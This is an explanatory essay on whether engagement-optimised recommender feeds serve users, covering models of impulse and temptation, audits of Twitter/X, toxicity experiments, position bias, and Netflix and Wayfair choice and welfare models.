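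Offering more choice can also leave a user worse off. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of catching the impulsive self's attention, a screen of ten has a 65% chance of doing so. A platform that chooses the number of thumbnails by testing engagement will therefore tend to show more than is best for the user. This is not always true, because a longer menu can also make the reflective self pickier about what is worth staying for.

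### A gap without weak self-control

Content that increases engagement can lower a user's utility even if her impulsive self never acts. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the content that maximises engagement is not the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. A drawn-out series of instructional videos could do the latter, if one short video would have taught her the same thing. With $p = 0$ and $W = 1$, content with $v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$ gives her a utility of 5 from 5 items, while content with $v = 1.4$ and $q = 0.9$ gives her a utility of only 4 from 10 items.

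*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), by Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and Akshit Kumar, describes a different gap, which arises even though users make no mistakes. At each visit, the user takes the best item on offer, or an outside option if that is better. Most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content. The platform does not know at first which kind a user prefers, though it can learn from her choices. But engagement measures only whether she picked something, not how much better it was than the alternative.

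Suppose, as a simplified example, that a feed has two slots and its user has niche tastes. Any given popular video appeals to her on 90% of her visits, and is then worth 2 more to her than her outside option. Any given niche video appeals to her on only 50% of her visits, but is then worth 10 more.

| What the feed offers her | Chance that she watches something | Average gain per visit |
|---|---|---|
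| Two popular videos | 99% | 1.98 |
| One popular and one niche video | 95% | 5.90 |

A platform that maximises engagement will show her two popular videos, even though the mixed feed would benefit her about three times as much. It will also never discover her taste, because it never offers her a niche video. Although she always chooses correctly, her record looks like that of someone who loves popular content.

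Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar prove that the engagement-maximising policy in their model never shows niche items. They propose showing new users a mixture of popular and niche items, then adapting to their choices. As the platform gives more weight to future visits, this policy comes closer to both the highest achievable utility and the highest achievable engagement. It reduces engagement only slightly because users who don't want the niche item can still choose a popular one. Unlike the user in the chips example, this user needs better options, and reminders to take a break would not help her.

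### Enrichment and temptation

The model by Anwar and colleagues is about which item a user picks rather than how long she stays. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what she gets from consuming it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

$$\text{choice score} = \lambda \times \text{enrichment} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{temptation}$$

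where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on enrichment when choosing. Her options always include something outside the platform. One of the researchers had first-hand experience of this. The first DVD they ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, and they returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

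The three videos from the earlier example show what follows for design. The scores below are invented and use $\lambda = 0.25$.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| News explainer | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Guitar lesson | 9 | 3 | 4.50 |
| Revising for an exam | 10 | 2 | 4.00 |

Suppose that she will otherwise scroll through another app. If the system recommends the guitar lesson, the most enriching of the three videos, she ignores it and scrolls instead, which gives her 1. If it recommends the fight, she watches it and gets 2. The news explainer is the best recommendation, because it is just tempting enough for her to choose it and gives her 6. If the system recommended the fight as well, she would watch that instead and get only 2. An extra option can therefore leave her worse off, whereas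 in standard models it is harmless because users can ignore it.

Now suppose that she would otherwise be revising for an exam. All three videos are more tempting than revision and less enriching. The system would therefore serve her best by recommending nothing, or something so dull that she goes back to revising, but few companies would want to build a system that does this.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user will choose something else. The proof assumes that the platform knows all the enrichment and temptation values and is unsure only of which outside option the user has at that moment. In practice, the platform would have to estimate these values. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing people's clicks with their ratings, assuming that people give enrichment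 more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one.

They tested the strategy on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. After 25 warm-up rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm recommended 15 items a round for 50 rounds. The new strategy gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the values from past data. Ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings when the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, because it kept users away from those options. An engagement-based feed can therefore be better for users than a feed of more enriching items that they ignore.

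They then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record what the site recommended or what people chose, so they treated a sample of each person's ratings as a series of choices and used a ratings-based recommender to simulate what that person might have seen at the time. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect only enrichment. They fitted their model to these data, then simulated another 50 rounds as if the fitted values were the true ones. Their strategy again performed best.

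These tests show that the estimation method can work if people behave as the model assumes. They are much weaker evidence that people do behave that way, because the simulated users followed the choice rule for which the strategy is provably optimal. The MovieLens test used real films and ratings, but nobody in it chose a film because of a recommendation.

### What the models assume

The most important assumption in the models of Kleinberg and Anwar is that one side of the user is right. Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, while Anwar and colleagues define enrichment as whatever the user genuinely wants to optimise. Suppose that in the session with 10 items and zero utility, the impulsive self got enjoyment worth 1 from each of the five unwanted items. A hedonist would then value the session at 5 instead of 0. Session data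 can't settle whether the reflective self deserves this authority, because that is an ethical question.

The basic Kleinberg model also assumes that the feed does not respond to the user, although real recommenders keep learning from what each user does. In addition, it assumes that using the feed today does not make her want it more tomorrow.

Users can therefore try to train the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the Kleinberg model to let them do so. In its example, a user wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Her reflective self decides whether to start a track, and her impulsive self decides how long to keep listening. If, once she starts, she plays 10 songs on average by the singer and 4 of calm music, she has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time before recommending calm music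 produces more listening. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so only sufficiently far-sighted users succeed. The rest end up with a feed that suits the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes the task much easier.

Foresight also protects users from expected losses. The user in the Kleinberg model knows what her visits are worth on average, so she may waste time but can never expect to end up worse off than if she had stayed away. A user without this knowledge may keep making visits that leave her worse off on average. With $v = 2$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$, a visit is worth −4 on average, but a user who wrongly believes that she will stop when she has had enough expects it to be worth 5, so she keeps coming back.

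Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studies naive users of this kind with data from an American app that sells a drama series in 80 one-minute episodes. In his model, temptation lasts for a limited number of minutes but restarts with each new clip, which makes short videos especially hard to resist. For example, each minute of watching might be worth 10 cents less to a user than her alternative, while she feels a pull worth 18.5 cents a minute (Bao's average estimate) for the next six minutes. A one-minute clip seems to offer her a gain of 8.5 cents, so she watches it, and then the next one. A 12-minute video would seem to cost her 9 cents, so she never starts it.

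To estimate such a model, Bao needed evidence of what people had planned to watch, which viewing records don't show. He inferred their plans from the token packages they bought to unlock episodes. Tokens cost about 62 cents an episode in the smallest package and 37 cents in the largest. Someone who plans to watch the whole series should buy the largest package, so a viewer who repeatedly buys the smallest probably didn't plan to go on. On this basis, Bao estimated that paying users intended to watch 28 minutes on average but watched 51.

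A cautious viewer might also buy a small package to find out whether she likes the series. In slides from May 2026, Bao (2026) tests this by calculating how much buyers of the smallest package at a given stage would have saved or lost by buying the next size up, including those who soon stopped watching. They would have lost money on average before episode 40, but saved between $0.20 and $2.62 each between episodes 40 and 70. Caution is therefore a poor explanation for small purchases by viewers who are already halfway through, though this part of the evidence rests on only about 250 observations.

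Bao's estimates of welfare are less stable than his estimates of overuse. In the 2025 draft, the average user gained $0.21 from the series, although 49.2% of users were worse off. In the 2026 slides, after he added learning to the model, the average user lost $0.25. In the abstract of a newer version, which the blog Marginal Revolution posted in September 2026, paying users still watch 82.1% more than they intended, but temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average instead of 6.6. Even though Bao could use prices to infer people's plans, his estimate of whether the average user gained or lost depended on how he modelled users' thinking.

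Averages also hide large differences between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, combined a randomised experiment with a model of habit and self-control, and attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, reports experimental results in which these problems added an average of 48 minutes of use a day. The increase was less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%, so a feed tuned to the average $p$ would suit neither group.

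## Do real feeds show people what they say they want?

The models of impulse and temptation explain how a feed could drift away from what its users would endorse, but we need data from real feeds to measure how far this has happened. The most direct test so far is by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected posts from people's Twitter feeds and asked those people about each post.

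### Twenty posts from each user's own feed

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. Each user installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts from her engagement-ranked timeline without letting her see them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from her chronological timeline, which shows what the accounts she follows have posted. They then showed her all the posts in random order and asked, for each one, whether she wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. She could answer "yes", "no" or "indifferent". Some people took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines.

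The researchers compared the ranked timeline with the chronological one to help separate the effect of ranking from users' own decisions about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in both.

| | Chronological | Engagement-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: user wants more like it | 63% | 65% |
| All posts: user does not | 13% | 13% |
| Political posts: user wants more like it | 60% | 56% |
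| Political posts: user does not | 16% | 22% |
| Political posts that express anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political posts that attack the other side | 37% | 44% |

Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked posts 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, where a standard deviation measures how much users' average ratings of the chronological timeline varied. That is a difference of only about 0.02 on the original scale, which runs from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes". For political posts, users rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower.

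The largest difference was in anger. Users judged the political posts in the engagement-ranked timeline to be 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those in the other timeline, or 0.3 points on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The difference looks larger in standard deviations because the researchers measured the spread across all posts, and most posts on Twitter are not angry. The two timelines contained similar numbers of political posts, so the algorithm mainly changed which political posts people saw. Users also said the engagement-ranked posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, although across all posts they felt happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

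Anger may not be the only reason users disliked the political posts. About 77% of the sample leaned left, and Milli and colleagues report in their supplement that right-leaning posts made up 16% of the political posts in these users' engagement-ranked timelines, compared with 8% in their chronological ones. Some of these users may have objected to the posts' politics more than to their tone. The engagement-ranked timelines also contained 1,387 posts by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, while the chronological ones contained 151. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had changed its code to boost his posts, which he denied. If the allegation was true, users saw some posts for reasons other than predicted engagement.

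### Ranking by what users said

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 posts as 1, 0 or −1 according to her answer and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they subtracted half a point from any post that attacked the other political side. This penalty only breaks ties, because it is too small to move a post she wanted below one she was indifferent to. The table shows how each ranking differed from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

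| Difference from chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Attacks on the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| How much users wanted the posts | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility, but mainly because users rejected posts from the other side and posts that attacked their own. They tolerated attacks on their opponents much more. Such attacks made up 34% of the political posts in the engagement-ranked timeline and 33% in the stated-preference one. The tie-break cut this to 17% while satisfying users' stated preferences just as well. Many posts tie when there are only three possible answers, so a designer can use the ties to pursue a second goal without showing people fewer posts that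 they want.

These results are exploratory, because Milli and colleagues preregistered their main comparisons but not the re-ranking. They also had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, half of them from the engagement-ranked timeline. They note that users might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them.

The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey. Answering questions about 20 posts in a row is tiring and unlike normal scrolling. The researchers also did not record what participants clicked, so they compared users' answers with the posts Twitter's algorithm selected, not with their own behaviour. Finally, they measured only one point in time. A ranking that rewards angry posts may lead people to write more of them, which would make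 the chronological timeline angrier too and hide part of the effect.

### Later audits of X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in a study that asked about people's values instead of individual posts. In autumn 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X and asked how important they found each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A language model then identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts each user followed. The researchers compared each user's ranking of the values with the ranking in those posts, using a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

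The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that made a post more likely to reach the main feed had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, for whom the correlation was −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

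Epstein and colleagues think that replies may explain much of this. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own values at between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to posts in order to object to them, and X has at times given a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. An algorithm that learns from these replies may show people more posts to object to. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it causally, and only about 65 of the 961 actions they recorded (6.8%) were replies.

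Treating such replies as a departure from someone's values is also a problem, since a user who cares about fairness may reply to an unfair post for that reason. It would still be a mistake to conclude that she wants a feed full of unfairness.

The chronological timeline is an imperfect guide to what people deliberately choose, because the algorithm affects whom they follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. They also began to follow conservative activists, and people kept following such accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed. An audit that uses followed accounts as its baseline may therefore count some of the algorithm's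 earlier influence as the user's own choice.

### Hiding toxic posts

An experiment that changes what people see can test more directly whether they engage with posts that make them worse off. In the summer of 2022, the economist George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues ran such an experiment, which one of the researchers describes in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. They asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. The extension counted a text as toxic if an algorithm predicted that at least two in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

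People used the platforms less when the extension hid toxic content. On Facebook, they spent about 9% less time a day and saw fewer advertisements. Across all three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. Users made up for some of the lost time on other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, even though the extension never hid anything they had written.

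On a revealed preference view, the fall in use suggests that the extension made people's feeds worse. To check this, the researchers ran a survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. They recorded whether people clicked to read the comments, then asked how much money they would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click. Some toxic posts, but not all, made people worse off by the second measure, so the experiment shows that a post can attract clicks and still lower welfare.

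Reducing hostility doesn't always reduce engagement either. In a Twitter experiment by Piccardi and others, cited by Milli and colleagues, moving posts hostile to political opponents further down the feed did not reduce liking or sharing. A Northwestern University experiment (2026) compared an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological feed with one that reduced the influence of very frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

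These results are compatible with those of the browser extension, which removed the posts. The other two experiments changed the posts' order or frequency, and a user may find something else to like when a few hostile posts disappear from the top of her feed.

### Automatic and deliberate choices

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slower, deliberate thinking (System 2). Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan apply this distinction to algorithms in *Automating Automaticity* (2023). They argue that people are more likely to favour their own group when they act automatically, and that software trained on such actions will reproduce the bias. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of the paper's Facebook evidence, ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to posts from people of their own race or religion, while ranking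 by stated preference reduced it.

The Twitter audit found the opposite for politics, since stated preferences produced a feed with fewer posts from the other side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political group deliberately as well as automatically. This makes sense, because many people would be embarrassed to discover that they skip posts by friends of another race but happy to say that they avoid the other party. More reflection will therefore remove a bias only if the person rejects it.

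Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared how the same people react to a feed with what they say they want in one. The participants were Americans aged 18 to 24. They first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. The posts came from high-quality and low-quality sources, judged partly by reliability ratings from the company NewsGuard. Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

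In interviews, participants arranged a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top and resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement-ranked feed, which differs from the result on Twitter.

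The study is better evidence about how people explain the gap than about how common it is. The final sample had only 20 people, and Kim and colleagues left out four others who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who did. The one-minute limit and the instruction to act on instinct also encouraged automatic choices. Participants also arranged feeds for somebody else, and a person may think that a young conservative ought to read fact-checks and a range of opinions without wanting to read them herself. However, one participant described a problem that a platform could fix. After liking a single conspiracy theory post, this participant received a flood of similar ones.

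### Engagement and quality

Companies have their own evidence that engaging posts are often worse. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on had found negative correlations, some large, between engagement and quality scores. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring. Another, from 2020, found that users rated the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world" more often than the average post.

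Several participants said the relationship was stronger for political and health posts, and posts that spread through long chains of sharing. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to move political posts up the feed. Participants from two other platforms said they also ranked political and health content differently.

*New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms, in which lower-quality news tended to get more engagement. The political slant that got the most engagement varied by platform.

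These correlations are easy to misread, because a platform mostly has data on posts that its ranking has already selected. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of four kinds of post: engaging and good, engaging and bad, dull and good, and dull and bad. Engagement and quality are then unrelated in the pool. If the platform hides only the dull and bad posts, every bad post that users see will be engaging, but only half of the good ones will be. An analyst who studies only the posts that users saw would find a negative correlation between engagement and quality that the ranking had created. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but report that participants often thought they had enough other evidence to believe the relationship was real.

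In two cases, engagement-ranked feeds contained less bad content than chronological ones. In the 2020 tests of chronological feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, people in a long-running chronological group saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. Removing a ranking algorithm can therefore make a feed worse, since this may also remove its quality filters. The results don't show that engagement itself favours quality, because all three platforms also used quality scores in their normal rankings.

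The relationship can also change with time. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. In a two-week test, the change would have looked like a failure.

### How large is the gap?

For the average post on Twitter, users' answers were almost the same whether the platform sorted by engagement or by time. By this standard, engagement ranking did little good, though it may also do little harm. On the scale from −1 to 1, the average answer was 0.51 for the chronological timeline, 0.53 for the engagement-ranked one and 0.89 for the ten posts that users rated highest. Engagement ranking therefore achieved about a twentieth of the improvement possible with the same posts. No real system could achieve all of it, because a platform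 has to predict most answers and its predictions can be weak.

The gap is wider for political posts, although users still wanted more than half of those in their engagement-ranked timelines. The gap also depends on which actions a platform counts. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, likes and reposts were consistent with people's values, while replies were not. Anyone who claims that engagement does or doesn't reflect what people want should therefore specify the kind of engagement and the kind of post.

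When users' answers and behaviour disagree, the answers are not necessarily closer to their considered preferences. A paid participant judging her fifteenth post in half an hour has little time to reflect, and may know no more about whether the post is true than she would while scrolling. She may also give the answer that makes her look good, or say she does not want to see an opposing argument that she would later be glad to have read.

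Some answers describe an ambition. In the three-video example, the user is much more likely to ask for more guitar lessons than to watch one. She may want to learn but be too tempted by the fight clip, in which case her answer is a better guide to what she wants than her viewing. Or she may like the idea of playing the guitar more than she likes practising. A platform could learn more by offering her lessons for a few weeks, at times when she isn't tired and with no fight clip beside them, and then asking whether she still wants them.

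## What can a record of choices show?

A company that wants to predict what people will watch next needs data on what they chose before, even if those choices are a poor guide to what they want. But a raw log may not record those choices well. It may show which video played but not whether the user selected it, what else was on her screen, or what would have happened if she had done nothing.

### Acts that select

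Some entries in a log record a selection, while others record only that something kept playing or stayed on the screen.

| Entry in the log | What the user did | What it shows about her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a film by name | Thought of it without a prompt | She picked it from everything that came to mind |
| Follow or save | Pressed a button | She chose to keep access, whether or not she uses it |
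| Click on a recommended video | Took an option from the screen | She picked it over the others she noticed |
| Autoplayed video that ran for 40 seconds | Did not stop it | Possibly nothing |
| Eight seconds on one post | Stopped scrolling | Possibly nothing, since she may have looked away |

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop of platform employees and academics who had found a similar distinction useful. Actions that take more effort or intent, such as writing a long comment, saving a post or registering for an event, tended to be better signs that a user would keep coming back. But they also found that how long someone lingers on an item is more informative than just whether she saw it, so lingering can help a model predict behaviour even when it involves no choice.

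Deliberate clicks can mislead too. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that people click, like or hide items to steer the algorithm, even when this doesn't match their interest in those items. The researchers also describe "tolerance", in which someone opens an item out of curiosity, realises she doesn't want it and carries on for a while anyway. In data from shopping and short-video platforms, they found that users who showed more signs of tolerance, such as clicks without a purchase and shallow viewing, were less active.

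This correlation could arise because bored users both skim and gradually stop coming back. However, Zou and colleagues also ran a live test on a video platform with millions of users, where they stopped treating such behaviour as ordinary interest when training the recommender. The share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. Treating the behaviour as ordinary interest had evidently made the recommendations slightly worse, though we cannot tell from the test which clicks were unwanted.

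### What was on the screen

Suppose that users click a cookery video in first place 10% of the time and a travel video in fifth place 4% of the time. The cookery video looks more popular, but fewer people look as far down as fifth place. A simple model separates the two effects:

$$\text{click rate} = \text{chance of looking} \times \text{chance of clicking after looking}$$

Suppose 10% of users click a cookery video in first place and 4% click a travel video in fifth. If everyone looks at first place but only 30% look at fifth, then 0.04 / 0.30 = 13% of the people who see the travel video click it, compared with 10% for the cookery video, so the travel video is more attractive. A recommender that learns from the raw click rates will leave it in fifth place, where it will keep getting few clicks.

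The answer depends heavily on the 30% figure, because the cookery video would be ahead again if more than 40% of users looked at fifth place. A platform can estimate the figure by shuffling positions at random for a small share of visits. If the same videos get 30% as many clicks in fifth place as in first, position must be responsible for the difference. Even then, the calculation assumes that position affects only whether people look. Some users may click the first video because they trust the platform to put the best one there, and a famous face may attract attention wherever it appears.

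Most Netflix titles are not on the screen when a subscriber chooses what to watch. According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, American subscribers have about 7,000 titles available, but most engagement with recommendations is with a block of 25 at the top left of the home page. When a subscriber has not watched a film, the most likely reason is that she never saw it there. To interpret her choices, an analyst needs to know which titles appeared on each visit, where they were placed and how the system selected them.

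### What happens if the user does nothing

The figures on hidden like counts that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% when people had to opt in and 35% when hiding was the default, help to show how much the default itself mattered. If the two groups were alike, these figures divide every 1,000 people roughly as follows:

- 7 would hide the counts even if they had to change a setting to do it.
- 650 would change a setting to see them.
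- 343 would keep whichever default they were given.

So most of the people who acted wanted to see like counts. The choices of the 343 reveal almost nothing about what they want. Some may not care, and others may not know that the setting exists. Users had to find a section of the settings menu to hide the counts on other people's posts, according to Meta's public announcement of the option, *Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook* (2021).

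The company had a reason to care about users who never changed the setting. The project behind it aimed to relieve the stress that teenagers felt over how many likes their posts received, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper based on internal documents. But an opt-in setting reaches only the teenagers who look for it. In 2026, Meta agreed in a settlement with state attorneys general to remove like counts for minors, according to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine*, so whether minors see like counts no longer depends on who changes a setting.

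A company can also choose which group to count. The Australian broadcaster SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports 2026 trial testimony about "Take a Break", which lets Instagram users set reminders to stop scrolling. In 2021, Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. It did not mention the low adoption rate, which internal documents put at 1.8%. The 90% figure suggests that the reminders suited people who wanted them, but not that everyone else would have kept them. Low adoption doesn't show that everyone else had rejected the reminders, either. A former Meta data scientist testified that few people used another tool, which silences notifications at night, partly because it was hard to find.

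The same caution applies to treating the small number of people who switch to a chronological feed as evidence that most prefer ranked ones. In a complaint under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) and three other organisations accused Meta of making the non-algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram awkward to select and impossible to set as the default. If that is right, users who want such a feed have to select it repeatedly, and those who give up will look in the data like users who prefer the ranked feed.

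### Modelling choices at Netflix

Economists use discrete choice models to predict how people's choices will change when the options do. Each option gets a score, which economists call its utility, and a higher score means a higher chance that the person takes it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* builds such a model of what a Netflix subscriber watches on a given day:

$$u_j = \text{match}_j + \text{bonus}_j \qquad\qquad P(j) = \frac{e^{u_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

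Here $\text{match}_j$ measures how well title $j$ fits the subscriber's viewing history, and $\text{bonus}_j$ is the boost the title gets if Netflix recommends it. The sum covers every title, and the 1 stands for watching nothing on Netflix that day.

Suppose that $e^{u}$ is 0.1 for a certain film and adds up to 0.9 for all the other titles. The subscriber then watches the film with probability 0.1 / 2.0 = 5%, something else with probability 45% and nothing with probability 50%. If a recommendation triples the film's value to 0.3, the total becomes 2.2 and the probabilities change to about 13.6%, 40.9% and 45.5%. The film gains 8.6 percentage points, but 4.1 of these come from other titles, so total viewing rises by only 4.5 points. A log of clicks on the recommendation would make its effect look much larger.

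The bonus is hard to estimate mainly because Netflix recommends films to people who are already likely to watch them. The researchers therefore compared subscribers who had similar histories but saw different recommendations. The recommendations differed partly because Netflix adds some random variation to learn from. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million Americans.

They then checked the model against a randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the rest. The researchers measured where viewers went when a title became less prominent. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results, which is strong evidence that it captures how people substitute one title for another.

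The model predicts that fewer people would watch something on a given day if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one:

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The kind of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Even random recommendations would therefore preserve 84% of engagement, in part because people also search for titles themselves.

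The researchers also found that a typical user to whom Netflix recommends a title is far more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't get the recommendation. About 51% of this difference arises because the first user was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 7% comes from the boost that a recommendation gives with any user, and the remaining 42% comes from the extra boost it gives with the users Netflix selects.

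The last figure depends partly on the model's assumption that a recommended title gets the same bonus for every user. Suppose again that the bonus triples $e^{u}$ for a title. A 1% chance of watching it then rises to about 3%, and a 10% chance rises to 25%. The model implies that recommendations work best on people who already lean towards a title. This is plausible, but the experiment tested how viewers moved between titles and did not test this pattern directly.

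The researchers "refrain from making precise claims" about what recommendations are worth to users. They explain that the bonus combines different mechanisms, since a recommendation can make people aware of a film and give them information about whether they will like it. A recommendation might also work because a large picture is hard to ignore. The same bonus could describe a subscriber who discovers a film she loves and one who watches whatever fills the screen, even though the first has gained more.

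### From choices to dollars

In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) do infer welfare from choices. They used a large randomised experiment at the online furniture retailer Wayfair, which showed some customers personalised rankings and others a list of bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. The researchers then fitted a model of how people search and how the retailer ranks its products. They concluded that the personalised ranking gave some weight to profit but still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what she actually pays.

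Prices make this calculation possible. If a model shows how much a higher price puts people off, an economist can convert its utilities into money. In the simplest choice models, the expected surplus from a set of options is

$$\text{surplus} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\Big(1 + \sum_k e^{u_k}\Big)$$

plus a constant, where $\alpha$ is the amount of utility lost for each dollar of price. Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for each film, so their choices between films contain no such exchange rate.

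Inferring welfare from purchases also requires assuming that the utility used to explain a purchase is the benefit the buyer gets from it. Purchase records cannot verify this assumption. Suppose a customer would pay up to \$100 for a lamp and buys it for \$80. In the model, her surplus is \$20. But if the lamp looked better in the photograph than it does at home and is worth only \$50 to her, she has lost \$30.

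An analyst who uses the formula above and treats a recommendation bonus as a real benefit will find a gain whenever recommendations change what people buy. In the film example, the total rose from 2.0 to 2.2. If the films were products in a shop and $\alpha$ were 0.02, the recommendation would appear to be worth $\ln(1.1)/0.02$, or about \$4.80 a visit, even if it only caught people's attention. Models of search can avoid this mistake by assuming that a high position makes a product easier to find but no more valuable.

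The assumption is easier to accept for furniture than for a feed. Furniture buyers spend money, usually compare several products and can often return one they regret buying. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* notes that the gains at Wayfair were uneven, so the average hides differences between customers. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* suggests that a retailer may choose to leave customers better off because it wants to keep them.

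### Do people return to what serves them?

Many engineers would say they trust behavioural data because, although a single click may be a mistake, someone who comes back month after month has had plenty of time to learn what a platform is worth to her. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by how they look. Customers who have tasted the apples can shop elsewhere, so return visits should contain information that clicks do not.

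YouTube's experience supports this. In 2012, it stopped ranking videos mainly by expected clicks and began relying on watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run. Videos with misleading titles would produce this pattern, because they attract clicks and then disappoint people.

Facebook found that such disappointment can take a long time to show. It removed many of the quality adjustments from the feeds of a random group of users, who mostly saw more clickbait and more links to pages full of advertisements as a result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users were more active by most measures after one month and saw about 0.4% more posts. A company that ended the test then would have concluded that people liked clickbait, but after two years these users were less active than others.

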